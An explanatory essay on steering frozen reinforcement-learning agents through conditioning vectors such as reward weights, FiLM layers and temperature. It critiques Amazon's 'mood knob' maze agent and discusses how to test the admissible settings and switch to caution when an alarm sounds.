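# Adjusting a frozen neural network through a small conditioning vector: what can and cannot be changed after training

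## What a conditioning vector is and why developers freeze the rest

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in a simulator, while a training program makes small changes to the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward is a score that the developer's code calculates at each step, based on distance covered, points won or some other result the developer wants. Many designs also keep a separate score, called the cost, that records harm or danger, such as a collision.

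A trained network normally has one way of doing its job. Training fixes how much tyre wear a racing agent accepts for a faster lap, or how close to its limits a drone flies, and the user can't change that without more training. Some developers therefore train the network to read a short list of numbers, the conditioning vector, alongside its observations. They then stop changing the weights, which makes it a frozen network, and change only the list. A particular value of the list is called a setting, and the person or program that chooses it during use is the supervisor. The list has one number for a racing drone, seven for a game-playing agent from Ubisoft, and eighteen for one from Sony.

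### One network, many policies

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions. An ordinary policy is π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o. The conditioned policy is π(a|o,m), where m is the conditioning vector. Fumarola and Ruan use this notation in *Mood Manifolds* for a proposal from Amazon.

When the conditioning vector m is fixed, π(a|o,m) is an ordinary policy. A frozen network with a conditioning vector is therefore a family of policies, and each setting of m selects one of them. By changing m, the supervisor can select only behaviours that training put into the family.

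### How training gives the numbers a meaning

An extra input gets its meaning from training. At the start of each episode (one full run of the task), the training program draws a setting at random. It uses that setting to compute the episode's reward and also feeds it to the network as input.

Most often the numbers are reward weights, the factors by which the components of the reward count in the total (no relation to the network's own weights, despite the name):

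total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A cost is subtracted from the total, so its weight can change which behavior scores higher. Suppose a fast route earns reward 10 at cost 4, and a slow route earns 7 at cost 1. With a weight of 0.5 on cost, the fast route scores 8 and the slow route 6.5. With a weight of 2, the fast route scores 2 and the slow route 5. The two routes tie at a weight of 1. A network that can't read the weight has to use one compromise for every weight drawn. If it can read the weight, training pushes it toward a reward-conditioned policy, which takes the fast route when the weight is below 1 and the slow route when it is above 1, because that earns a higher score.

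In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) used this method at Ubisoft to build agents that could test unfinished games in many playing styles. Their agent, CARI, controls three heroes against five enemies in a small turn-based shooter. Its seven reward weights cover things like stabbing an enemy (from −1 to 3), the distance between teammates (−3.5 to 3.5) and winning (0 to 20). They chose these ranges by hand. They point out that the learning problem stays well posed because, although the reward changes from episode to episode, the same input, including the reward weights, always earns the same reward. A standard algorithm therefore works without changes.

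Training CARI took one 15-hour run, while training separate agents for the seven styles took seven runs totalling 105 hours. CARI won more games than the dedicated agent in five of the seven styles. When the setting favoured a tightly grouped team, for example, CARI won 72% of games, compared with 44% for the dedicated agent. Some of that gain may come from following the style less strictly, since CARI's heroes stood 4.8 cells apart on average and the dedicated agent's stood 3.0 cells apart. With the sniper setting, CARI won 67% of games, compared with 77% for the dedicated agent.

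Choosing the weights was still awkward, because a designer can't tell from a weight of 1.7 on stabbing how much stabbing to expect. In *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) conceded that CARI's styles weren't guaranteed to cover those of human players, and that they had no straightforward way to find the weights that would reproduce a given player. Their next agent, CARMI, takes targets as input instead of reward weights. Each target sets how often the agent should do something relative to human players on the same level. For example, a target of −1.96 for shots means shooting as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least. The agent is rewarded for finishing close to the targets.

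With data from only 25 players, CARMI matched the human spread of styles more closely than CARI did on the training levels (a divergence of 6.69 against 9.34, where lower is closer). On two levels held back for testing, the two agents were about equally far from the human spread. CARMI's win rate on those levels correctly rose for the two groups of players who found them easier and fell for the group who found them harder, though the error margins are wide.

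The range of settings drawn during training matters a great deal. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) trained agents to play the shooter game Doom with a goal vector that weighs ammunition, health and kills. They trained one network on a single fixed goal and two others on a new goal for each episode. The weights ranged from 0 to 1 for one of these two networks and from −1 to 1 for the other. The table gives average health at the end of an episode under two goals set after training.

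| Goal at test time | Fixed goal in training | Random goals, 0 to 1 | Random goals, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| Keep ammunition and health, avoid kills | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The middle network does well on the first goal and badly on the second, presumably because it had never trained with a negative weight on kills. CARI's behaviour, however, kept shifting in the expected direction somewhat beyond its trained ranges. Flexibility only modestly reduced performance on the standard goal, where the fixed network, which had trained for that goal, averaged 33.6 kills and the other two averaged 31.5 and 28.9.

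*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained at Sony for the commercial game Horizon Forbidden West with 18 style weights. Drawing all 18 independently during training gave clearly worse results because many of the styles contradict one another, so in most episodes the program switched on one style and left the other 17 at zero. The frozen agent follows requests closely, and the user can choose how much winning to give up for style. As the weight on close combat rises, the win rate drops from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. Training held the setting fixed within each episode, yet when the experimenters changed the requested weapon mid-fight, the agent switched in 3.5 steps on average, which is under a second of play.

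Another method takes fewer resources but may give less control. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) let the agent gather experience under only one reward, then calculate from the stored record what it would have scored under other rewards. They report that the trained policy adjusts to related objectives without further training, but Capobianco and colleagues judge that it generalises poorly to those other rewards unless it is trained further.

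### Feeding the vector in

The plainest way to give a network its setting is concatenation, which appends m to the observation. The first layer then computes its hidden features, the intermediate numbers h that later layers work on, as

h = σ(W·[o, m] + b) = σ(Wₒ·o + Wₘ·m + b)

where W and b are trained weights (Wₒ and Wₘ are the parts of W that multiply o and m) and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. For a given setting the term Wₘ·m is the same whatever the agent observes. All that m does in this layer is shift each feature, before σ, by a constant.

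FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, adds a scale to the shift. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, designed it for answering questions about images, with the question in the role of m. If F is a hidden feature,

FiLM(F) = γ(m)·F + β(m)

and a small extra network computes the scale γ and the shift β from m. Take a feature with the value 3 and no shift. A scale of 2 makes it 6, a scale of 0 shuts it off, and a scale of −1 turns it into −3. Concatenation, as Perez and colleagues observe, is equivalent to FiLM with γ stuck at 1. It is less feeble than that sounds, since later layers can turn a shift into something more complicated.

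In *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2023) tested how much the choice between concatenation and FiLM matters in practice on a racing quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The conditioning number is the drone's maximum thrust-to-weight ratio, which a user can change in flight to make it fly more or less aggressively. In simulation, across limits from 1.6 to 4.5, the concatenation policy flew laps 2.63% slower on average than policies trained for one limit each, and the plain FiLM policy flew them 2.80% slower. However, the FiLM policy completed the track at the lowest limit, where the concatenation policy crashed. The best design used a FiLM layer and also fed the number in directly. It came within 0.6% of the single-limit policies in simulation and within 2% on a real drone. Each simulated figure comes from the best of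 three training runs, so small gaps between designs deserve some caution.

Training penalized thrust commands above the limit, so the drone tends to stay below it. This is a weaker constraint than a hard cap on the motors.

### Temperature, the simplest adjustable number

Many policies end in a layer that gives each action a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

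π(a|o) = exp(zₐ/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

The sum runs over all the actions, and T is the temperature. Take three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 the scores are halved, so the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the agent takes the lowest-scored action about twice as often as before.

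A developer can adjust the temperature of any finished policy that ends in a softmax, with no special training. Raising the temperature makes the agent more erratic and lowering it makes the agent more predictable, but the ranking of the actions stays the same. If the fast route has a higher score than the slow one, the agent will prefer it at every temperature. Changing that preference requires a setting that affects how the network computes the scores.

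### A decade of earlier work

In 2015, Schaul, Horgan, Gregor and Silver proposed universal value function approximators, networks that estimate future reward from both the situation and a goal. Dosovitskiy and Koltun, who described their work as closest to that framework, presented the Doom agent at a machine learning conference in 2017. FiLM was presented at another machine learning conference in 2018, CARI at a games conference in 2021, CARMI in 2022 and the quadrotor in 2023. All of these are peer-reviewed conference papers, and the quadrotor was the only agent among them that acted in the physical world. The 2026 papers by Sony and by Nauman and colleagues are preprints, and Sony's method is openly based on the 2015 proposal.

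### Why freeze the weights

The obvious reason to freeze the rest of the network is to avoid the time and energy that retraining takes. *Tunable Behaviours in Sequential Social Dilemmas using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (O'Callaghan and Mannion) notes that an agent typically needs retraining when someone wants a different behaviour. CARI's 15 hours of training produced one agent for one small game, and a designer searching for the right reward weights may want to try dozens. *Knobs of the Mind* (Fumarola and Ruan, 2025), by researchers at Amazon, gives the same motive, citing the hours and energy that retraining consumes.

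Where safety is at stake, testing probably matters more than computing time. The usual alternative to a conditioning vector is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) describes this as direct updates to a single set of parameters that all objectives share. A change meant for one behaviour can therefore disturb others, so the developer can no longer assume that earlier test results still hold. With frozen weights, a test result for one setting of the vector remains valid for that setting. It is little evidence about untested settings, so the developer still has to test the whole admissible range, the set of settings that the operator permits.

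Freezing also makes changes easy to undo, because restoring the vector's old values restores exactly the old policy, even in the middle of a flight. Fine-tuning can also be undone if the developer kept a copy of the earlier weights, but that requires swapping out the network. However, freezing preserves the network's faults along with its skills.

A text prompt also leaves a language model's weights unchanged. But the prompt is text like the rest of the input, and its effect depends on what the model learned from text in general. Nobody specified in advance what "be careful" would change, or by how much. A reward weight has its own slot in the input and a definition in the reward formula, and a tester can sweep it across its range, but it covers only the few things the developer thought of.

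An output filter lets the network choose an action, then blocks or replaces it if it isn't allowed. A program that clips the drone's motor commands would enforce the thrust limit whatever the network had learned, which the conditioning number can't guarantee. But with only the filter, the policy would still fly as though full thrust were available, and might take a corner it could no longer complete. Using both works better than using either alone, because the conditioning number shifts the policy towards gentler flight and the filter clips any commands that still exceed the limit.

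All of these conditioning vectors were part of training. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the internal activations of a finished language model, are mathematically similar, since the β in FiLM is also added to hidden features. But the later layers of a FiLM network were trained with the addition in place, while those of the language model were not, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a steering vector does.

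## Amazon's mood vector: why the frozen network must read the setting

In July 2025, Amazon demonstrated a maze-running agent in the sponsors' exhibition at ICML, a machine learning conference. In their abstract, Fumarola and Ruan promised to train the agent once, "lock every weight" and then change its behaviour with three "mood knobs". They named the knobs after dopamine and serotonin, brain chemicals that alter how neurons respond without rewiring them. The dopamine knob is supposed to set how hard the agent chases reward, and the two serotonin knobs are supposed to set how much it explores and how cautious it is near danger.

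The conference's website also has the slides and two papers by the same pair, both titled *Mood Manifolds*. The slides and the first paper don't show how most of the knobs could affect the frozen network's actions. The revised paper describes a new agent, MC-PPO, which takes the three numbers as input.

None of this work appears to have gone through peer review. According to ICML's *Expo Call for Talks and Panels*, the organisers judged sponsors' proposals on general interest, potential impact and timeliness. The call doesn't cover demonstrations. Fumarola's CV lists the work only as an exhibition presentation. All the figures for Amazon's agents come from their developers.

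### The first paper's frontier came from many networks

The agent in the first paper has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and after each step the training program compares that prediction with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after the step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. A positive δ means the step went better than expected, so training makes that action more likely.

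Fumarola and Ruan insert three gains into this procedure. The caution gain k_risk lowers the reward near a hazard from R to R − k_risk·ρ, where ρ rises as a ghost gets closer. The dopamine gain k_DA multiplies δ. The exploration gain k_ent adds a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. All three affect how training adjusts the weights, but none is an input to the actor, which is still an ordinary π(a|s).

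They tried four values of the dopamine gain and three of each of the others, for 36 settings in total. They trained each setting separately for 50,000 episodes from five random starting points, resetting the weights between runs, which produced 180 networks. In Pac-Mind, a maze with pellets and ghosts, the cautious settings typically earned returns of 100 to 110, often with collision rates below 0.8%. The impulsive settings earned more than 150, with collision rates as high as 4.5%.

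This is decent evidence that an agent trained with a penalty for danger is more careful. The caution gain alone cut collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% and return from 134 to 115. But the result is not evidence for the pair's conclusion that one finished network can move between these behaviours.

The dopamine gain is puzzling even as a training control. With the other two gains at zero, a dopamine gain of 4 multiplies every weight adjustment by 4 before it reaches Adam, the program that applies the adjustments. Adam rescales adjustments by their recent size, so most of that factor should cancel. The cap on large adjustments might leave some difference, but the reported rise in return from 134 to 155 seems large.

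They also describe switching an agent trained with the impulsive gains to the cautious ones at step 100 of an episode. Within tens of steps, it acts more randomly and stays further from the ghosts. The printed algorithm could not produce this change without further learning. They call the traces "illustrative" in the caption, and list among the paper's limitations that the gains stay fixed within each episode. On their project page, *Mood Swings*, they nevertheless present the switch as an experimental result, next to the same 36-setting frontier.

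### Which gain reaches the action in the slides

The slides are more specific about freezing. Fumarola and Ruan train a network with 1.3 million weights for 50,000 episodes and then stop all learning. From that point the agent chooses actions with

π(a|s) = softmax( (z(s,a) + η·A(s,a)) / τ )

where z is the actor's score for an action and η is a fixed scale. The term A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the action's advantage. Q predicts the reward to come after that particular action and V the reward to come from the situation in general, so A is positive for better-than-usual actions.

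For a gain to steer the frozen agent, it has to change z, A or τ. The scores z come from frozen weights that don't take the gains as input. The dopamine gain appears in the rule that trains the critic:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·k_DA·[R − k_risk·ρ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The rule for Q has the same form. According to the slides' appendix, the step size α is 0 after training, so the whole correction is 0 whether the dopamine gain is 1 or 2. The caution gain is inside the same bracket, so it has no effect either. V, Q and therefore A stay as they were at the end of training. The agent may still calculate the modified reward at every step, but that reward doesn't affect which action it takes.

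That leaves the exploration gain, which sets the temperature τ = exp(k_ent). Its range in the slides is −2 to 2, so τ runs from about 0.14 to 7.4. For three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0, the agent would take the top action more than 99.9% of the time at one end of the range and about 38% of the time at the other. This is a real effect, but like any change of temperature it can't make the agent prefer a safer route. (Taken literally, the appendix divides by τ outside the exponential, where it would cancel, and then no gain would do anything. An earlier slide has it inside the softmax, which must be what they meant.)

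This interpretation is based on the printed formulas, and the code may have worked differently. Connecting the caution gain would have been easy, for instance by training a separate critic to predict danger and subtracting k_risk times its prediction from each action's score, but the slides show no such step.

Some of the reported results are hard to reconcile with a frozen network. Removing the caution gain raised the collision rate from 0.025 to 0.117. Removing the dopamine gain cut reward from 0.87 to 0.69, which the pair partly attributed to "sluggish learning", but a frozen network doesn't learn. They probably trained new networks without each gain. They also list physical robots among the domains where the method had worked, and the abstract mentions a robot dog, but neither the slides nor the first paper contains measurements from a robot.

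### Why an unread number cannot steer

The revised paper includes the missing requirement as Proposition 3. Fumarola and Ruan prove that if the conditioning vector m appeared only in the training loss, a frozen policy π(a|o) gives the same action probabilities for every value of m.

Once training has stopped, the policy computes its probabilities by a fixed calculation from only the observation and the stored weights. Changing m changes neither, so the probabilities stay the same.

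The mood vector m had its effect during training. A network trained with a caution gain of 1 has different weights from one trained with a gain of 0, and changing the 1 to a 0 afterward doesn't change those weights. To get the network trained with a gain of 0, the developer has to train again or load that network.

The forward pass is the calculation from observation to action, including any step after the network's last layer. Temperature therefore counts as something the policy reads, even though an ordinary network never takes it as an input. The proposition does not cover an agent that keeps learning, because a gain term in the training loss can still change its weights.

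A frozen policy must read m to be controllable, but reading m is far from enough to make that control useful. By Fumarola and Ruan's definition, a frozen policy has "deployment mood control" if two settings of m give different action probabilities for at least one observation. A network whose probabilities change very slightly in one corner of the maze would qualify, as would any policy with an adjustable temperature. Experiments are needed to determine whether the control is useful.

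### How MC-PPO works

MC-PPO stands for mood-conditioned PPO. PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a common training method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The conditioning vector is now

m = (β_R, β_C, τ)

where β_R is the weight on reward, β_C the weight on cost, and τ a number from 0 to 1 that controls temperature. Over an episode, training maximises β_R × reward − β_C × cost, plus τ times a bonus for randomness.

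The training program draws a new setting for each episode, with a reward weight between 0.5 and 3 and a cost weight between 0.05 and 3. In a fifth of episodes, it uses one of four named settings instead of a random one.

The early layers process the observation without using the setting. The setting then enters through FiLM in the last two layers before the action scores:

h′ = σ( γ(m)·LN(Wh + b) + η(m) )

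LN is a standard step that rescales the features to a common range, and γ and η are FiLM's scale and shift. The scales start close to 1, so at first the agent trains much like an ordinary one. Finally the network divides the action scores by a temperature

T = T_min·(T_max/T_min)^τ

If T_min were 0.5 and T_max were 2, τ = 0 would give a temperature of 0.5, τ = 0.5 would give 1, and τ = 1 would give 2. A higher τ always raises the temperature, but it doesn't guarantee more random actions, because τ also enters through FiLM and can change the scores.

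Two critics predict reward and cost separately, and training weighs their verdicts only afterwards:

advantage = β_R × (reward advantage) − β_C × (cost advantage)

Suppose a shortcut past a ghost brings 3 more reward and 2 more cost than expected. With the "seeking" setting, where β_R = 2 and β_C = 0.25, its advantage is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so training makes the shortcut more likely. With the "cautious" setting, where β_R = 1 and β_C = 2, its advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, so training makes it less likely. Because the network reads m, it can learn to take the shortcut under one setting and avoid it under the other. A single critic would have to predict a weighted sum of reward and cost whose weights change every episode.

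Fumarola and Ruan add one more term to the training loss, because a network can receive m and still not use it:

penalty = 0.01 × KL(π_m, π_m+ν)/‖ν‖² − 0.005 × min(JS(π_m, π_m̄), d₀)

KL and JS are two standard measures of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The KL, or smoothness, term compares the policy at m with the policy after a small random change ν to m, and penalises abrupt jumps in behaviour. The JS, or separation, term rewards the network for behaving differently at m and at another setting m̄. The cap d₀ keeps training from pushing the two behaviours apart without limit.

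After training, the developer freezes everything, including the small network that computes the FiLM scales. The setting mechanism adds 0.7% to the number of weights.

### What one frozen network covered

The main tests used two small simulated worlds. Pac-Mind++ is a 20 × 20 maze in which the agent sees only its surroundings. MiniHack-HazardRooms has lava, spikes and monsters on the way to an amulet. Fumarola and Ruan trained each method from 12 random seeds, froze the weights, and ran 512 episodes for each seed and setting, on layouts that hadn't appeared in training.

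They summarise each method by its hypervolume. Each setting gives a point, with return on one axis and low cost on the other. Hypervolume is the area that at least one point matches or beats on both axes, scaled so that higher is better.

| Method | Pac-Mind++ | MiniHack | Networks deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Gains in the training loss only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 |
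| Adjustable temperature only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1 |
| PPO with a fixed cost limit | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Setting appended to the observation | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1 |
| FiLM, single critic | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 64 specialists | 0.85 | 0.79 | 64 |
| MC-PPO | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1 |

The loss-only row corresponds to Proposition 3 in the experiments. The gains varied during training, but the finished actor didn't take them as input, and its 0.39 is within the error margins of ordinary PPO's 0.36. Fumarola and Ruan report that its sensitivity to the setting after freezing was "almost zero". This is a little odd, because by their proposition it should be exactly zero when they compare action probabilities on the same observations. The temperature-only agent most closely matches the formulas in the slides, and it covers a good deal less than MC-PPO.

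Hypervolume is a slightly unfair way to judge ordinary PPO and PPO with a fixed cost limit, because each produces a single compromise, and one point covers little area even when it's excellent.

More surprisingly, one network, MC-PPO, outscored 64 specialists, each trained for one setting on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Its edge probably comes from the compromises it reaches between those settings, which add area, rather than from better play at the settings themselves. Fumarola and Ruan say that it approaches the specialists at those settings but doesn't beat them everywhere. The gap is also small, with 95% intervals that overlap in MiniHack and are barely separate in Pac-Mind++.

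Another drawback of specialists is that two networks trained separately can behave differently in ways unrelated to caution. At the boundary where the supervisor would swap one specialist for another, the action probabilities jumped by 0.41 on the JS measure, compared with 0.08 for MC-PPO. This jump matters in the test where a hazard alarm changes the setting mid-episode.

An operator also needs to predict what an untested setting will do. To test whether this is possible, Fumarola and Ruan drew 96 new settings and estimated the return and cost of each from neighbouring settings they had already measured. On a normalised scale, the estimates were off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.108 when the network received the setting by plain concatenation. All 96 seem to lie inside the range covered in training, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be outside that range.

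They also ran a small pilot in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator with continuous movement. MC-PPO scored 0.78 and 0.68 on two tasks, against 0.69 and 0.60 for concatenation. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the pilot included no comparison with specialists.

### What the named settings did

The revised paper gives measured results for six settings in Pac-Mind++.

| Setting | Reward weight | Cost weight | τ | Return | Collisions |
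|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 141 | 2.4% |
| Seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Exploratory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 148 | 3.1% |
| High reward, high caution | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 158 | 1.6% |
| Low reward, high caution | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 96 | 0.4% |

Changing the mood vector from seeking to cautious reduces the return by about a fifth and collisions by more than four-fifths, with no change to the weights. The earlier versions were supposed to produce this result.

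The name of a setting can mislead, though. A pellet adds 1 reward and a collision subtracts 1, so under the cautious setting's weights a collision cancels the reward from just two pellets. Much of the deterrent must come from other parts of the game. A collision ends the episode, which forfeits all later reward, and the agent also loses a little reward for each step it spends close to a ghost. If a collision didn't end the game, the same weights might produce a much less careful agent.

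The table also shows a higher return and fewer collisions at the "high reward, high caution" setting than at neutral. This is puzzling because doubling both weights doubles every route's score and leaves their order unchanged, so as far as reward and cost go, the two settings should produce the same behaviour. They also differ in τ, which may explain some of the gap. If τ doesn't explain all of it, the network performed worse at neutral than it could have, perhaps because larger weights gave their episodes more influence on training. Either way, an operator who cares only about return and collisions has no reason to choose neutral or exploratory, since the doubled weights did better than either on both measures.

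Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a real four-legged robot. In *PROMO*, they trained one policy that takes three weights as input, for following commands, stability and saving energy. Of 100 settings sampled in simulation, 67 were unbeaten, meaning no other sampled setting was at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. They warn that a policy can cover a broad range of compromises and still be hard to control reliably if changing the setting doesn't change behaviour predictably. So they also checked whether raising a weight improved the matching objective, and found an average correlation of 0.843.

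On the physical robot, with five trials per condition, changing only the setting cut energy use by up to 30.4% and position error by up to 38.7% compared with equal priorities. The paper is under submission to the IEEE, so it hasn't completed peer review either, but it reports the kind of measurement that Amazon's robot-dog claim lacks.

Mousa and colleagues also fixed the weights of the reward terms for posture and foot timing, which a robot needs to walk at all, so the operator could not change them. With this design, the robot fell in 6% of difficult simulated trials, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs.

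### When the network receives the setting but ignores it

Collapse occurs when a network receives the conditioning vector but learns to ignore it. This can happen during training because one average behaviour scores tolerably under most settings and is easier to learn than a range of behaviours that vary with the setting.

Fumarola and Ruan count a training run as collapsed if its action probabilities barely differ across the test settings (an average JS difference below 0.02). With plain concatenation, 3 of 12 runs collapsed. With FiLM, 1 of 12 did, and adding separate critics and the temperature step did not change that number. No run collapsed in the full design, which includes the smoothness and separation terms.

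These counts are too small to settle which component helps. If both designs were equally prone to collapse, a split as uneven as 3 to 0 would still occur about one time in five. The hypervolume scores are firmer evidence. In Pac-Mind++ they rise from 0.72 with concatenation to 0.80 with FiLM and 0.86 with separate critics, and the last two additions raise them by only 0.04 more.

A separate group found the same problem and arrived at similar remedies. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from Pennsylvania State University, describe networks that ignore changing preferences and settle on a safe average. Their method also uses PPO and a separate prediction for each objective. Against collapse they add

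( KL(π_m, π_m′) − α·‖m − m′‖ )²

to the training loss, where m′ is a setting near m. The term is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in setting, so it penalises both a network that ignores the setting and one that overreacts to it. MC-PPO needs two terms for that.

Ambadkar and colleagues also looked at why such networks learn poorly. In 36% to 53% of training steps on their simulated control tasks, the objectives pulled the weights in opposing directions. If training adds up the objectives before PPO limits the size of an update, the opposing signals partly cancel, and in their experiments 60% to 65% of the signal disappeared. They therefore apply the limit to each objective separately and then add up the results. MC-PPO adds first, so by their analysis it probably loses some of its training signal too, though they didn't test MC-PPO.

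Their single network also beat ensembles of 200 networks when total experience was strictly limited. This calls for caution about Amazon's 64 specialists too, because a library of networks looks worse when its members share a training budget, and Fumarola and Ruan don't make clear whether each specialist had the full budget.

### Compromises that no weights select

The weighted sum limits even a network that uses its setting perfectly. Suppose an agent can take one of three routes.

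| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 0.2 |
| C | 8 | 0.75 |

A has a higher cost than C and B has a lower reward, so neither beats C on both measures. C is a reasonable choice, for example, for an operator who wants the most reward without ever exceeding a cost of 0.8.

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. If w is the cost weight divided by the reward weight, the scores are 10 − w for A, 7 − 0.2w for B and 8 − 0.75w for C. C beats A only if w is above 8 and beats B only if w is below about 1.8, so no setting selects C. The agent takes A when w is below 3.75 and B when it is above 3.75.

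On a graph of reward against cost, C lies below the straight line between A and B. Weighted sums can find only options on the outer boundary, called the convex hull, and C is inside it. Textbooks have long covered this limitation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example with mining sites, and Fumarola and Ruan acknowledge that MC-PPO may miss such compromises.

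The standard reply is that the operator can do better than C by mixing A and B. An agent that takes A on half its trips and B on the other half averages a reward of 8.5 and a cost of 0.6, both better than C's. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes the general result that weighted sums find every unbeaten policy once policies may be random. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) credits a 2009 paper by Vamplew and colleagues with showing that policies on the convex hull are enough to build all the others.

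In practice the weights won't produce the half-and-half mix on their own. At w = 3.75 routes A and B tie, as does every mixture of them, and at any other value one of the two routes is the best choice. Raising MC-PPO's temperature doesn't help much, because it randomises each step instead of choosing between whole routes. The supervisor would have to do the mixing, for instance by tossing a coin before each trip and setting w to 3 or 5.

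The mix is also better only on average. Half of the trips still take route A and cost 1, which would exceed a limit of 0.8 per trip. Route C is the best of the three for an operator with that limit, but no choice of weights will make the agent take it.

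## Testing the settings before use and switching on an alarm

An operator who deploys a network like MC-PPO has to decide which settings to permit and when to switch between them. Fumarola and Ruan propose testing a grid of settings before deployment to choose which ones to permit. They also tried a rule that switches to a cautious setting mid-episode when danger is predicted.

### Charting the settings

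To build the grid, the developer freezes the network, picks several levels for each number in the vector, and runs the agent at every combination, recording the range of returns and costs. The developer also measures how much the action probabilities differ between neighbouring settings on the same observations.

The developer then marks the regions where cost rises faster than the monitor can react, so that the supervisor can avoid them. The grid also determines how far the supervisor may move the vector in one step. The steps have to be small where neighbouring settings produce very different actions, or the agent's behaviour may change abruptly.

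Fumarola and Ruan describe these checks as "empirical rather than formal guarantees". They don't give thresholds for the checks, or an admissible range for either of their games.

They describe what goes wrong at extreme settings. With a very large weight on cost, the agent can freeze because it expects a high cost almost everywhere nearby. A high temperature makes it dither in narrow passages that need precise moves, such as the dungeon's lava corridors. A large weight on reward combined with a small weight on cost produces unsafe shortcuts. They consider these failures predictable from what each number means, and suggest using the failures to set the range of allowed values.

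Other adjustable agents have failed where their designers would least want them to. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated boats whose caution the user can adjust after training. The network predicts a spread of possible returns for each action, and the user chooses what fraction of them to count, starting from the worst. Suppose one action could return 0, 10, 10 or 10, and another 4, 5, 5 or 6, all equally likely. The first action has the better average if all the returns count (7.5 against 5), but the second is better if only the worst quarter counts (4 against 0).

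At the worst-quarter setting, which should therefore be the most careful, the boats collided or left the permitted area in about nine runs out of ten. With half or more of the predictions counted, they failed in 4% to 18% of runs, depending on the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues think the worst-quarter setting discards too much of what the network has learned. An operator who assumed that the lowest number was the safest would have chosen the worst setting available, but a grid test would have revealed the high failure rate.

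Developers can run the same kind of test on physical machines, though usually with far fewer trials. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), a low-speed vehicle drove 60 trials in each of three styles and had seven collisions in total. It kept the largest average distance from obstacles in the conservative style, at 1.41 metres compared with 0.94 metres in the aggressive style. The moderate style had the highest success rate, at 95%.

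### Rare collisions and large grids

An operator can measure how risky a setting is by testing it, but every setting may be too risky. In the maze, the most cautious setting that Fumarola and Ruan list still leads to collisions in 0.4% of episodes. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one collision is about one in three.

Much smaller failure rates also add up over long use. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a self-driving car whose driving policy fails in hazardous situations at a rate of 10⁻⁵. In the worst case studied, the chance of an accident passes 3% after 9,100 hours.

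Ruling out rare failures takes many test episodes. If an agent completes n episodes without a collision, its true collision rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the 95% upper limit). Fumarola and Ruan ran 512 episodes for each network and setting, so even with no collisions in those episodes, the true rate could be nearly 0.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 collision-free episodes for every setting.

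The number of settings grows quickly with the length of the vector. Four levels on each of three axes make 64 settings, and testing each for 30,000 episodes would take 1.9 million episodes, which is feasible in a fast simulator. With ten axes there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, and testing them all to the same standard would take 31 billion episodes.

A developer could test fewer settings and estimate the rest from their neighbours, which worked well for MC-PPO's average return and cost. I would trust those estimates less for rare collisions, because a small dangerous region can lie between two safe settings.

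Permitting fewer settings is a more reliable remedy. Sony's game agent has 18 style weights, so four levels of each give about 69 billion combinations. Its training mostly switched on one style at a time, and an operator who permits only one active style has 55 settings to test, including the one with every style off.

### Switching when the alarm sounds

Fumarola and Ruan promised "real-time caution when danger spikes" in their exhibition abstract, and the revised paper tests it. The alarm comes from the cost critic, the part of MC-PPO that predicts future cost. The supervisor divides the critic's score by a running measure of how much that score normally varies. When the result passes a threshold, the supervisor moves the vector from the seeking setting (2, 0.25, 0.2) to a cautious one (1, 2, 0.4) over 10 steps.

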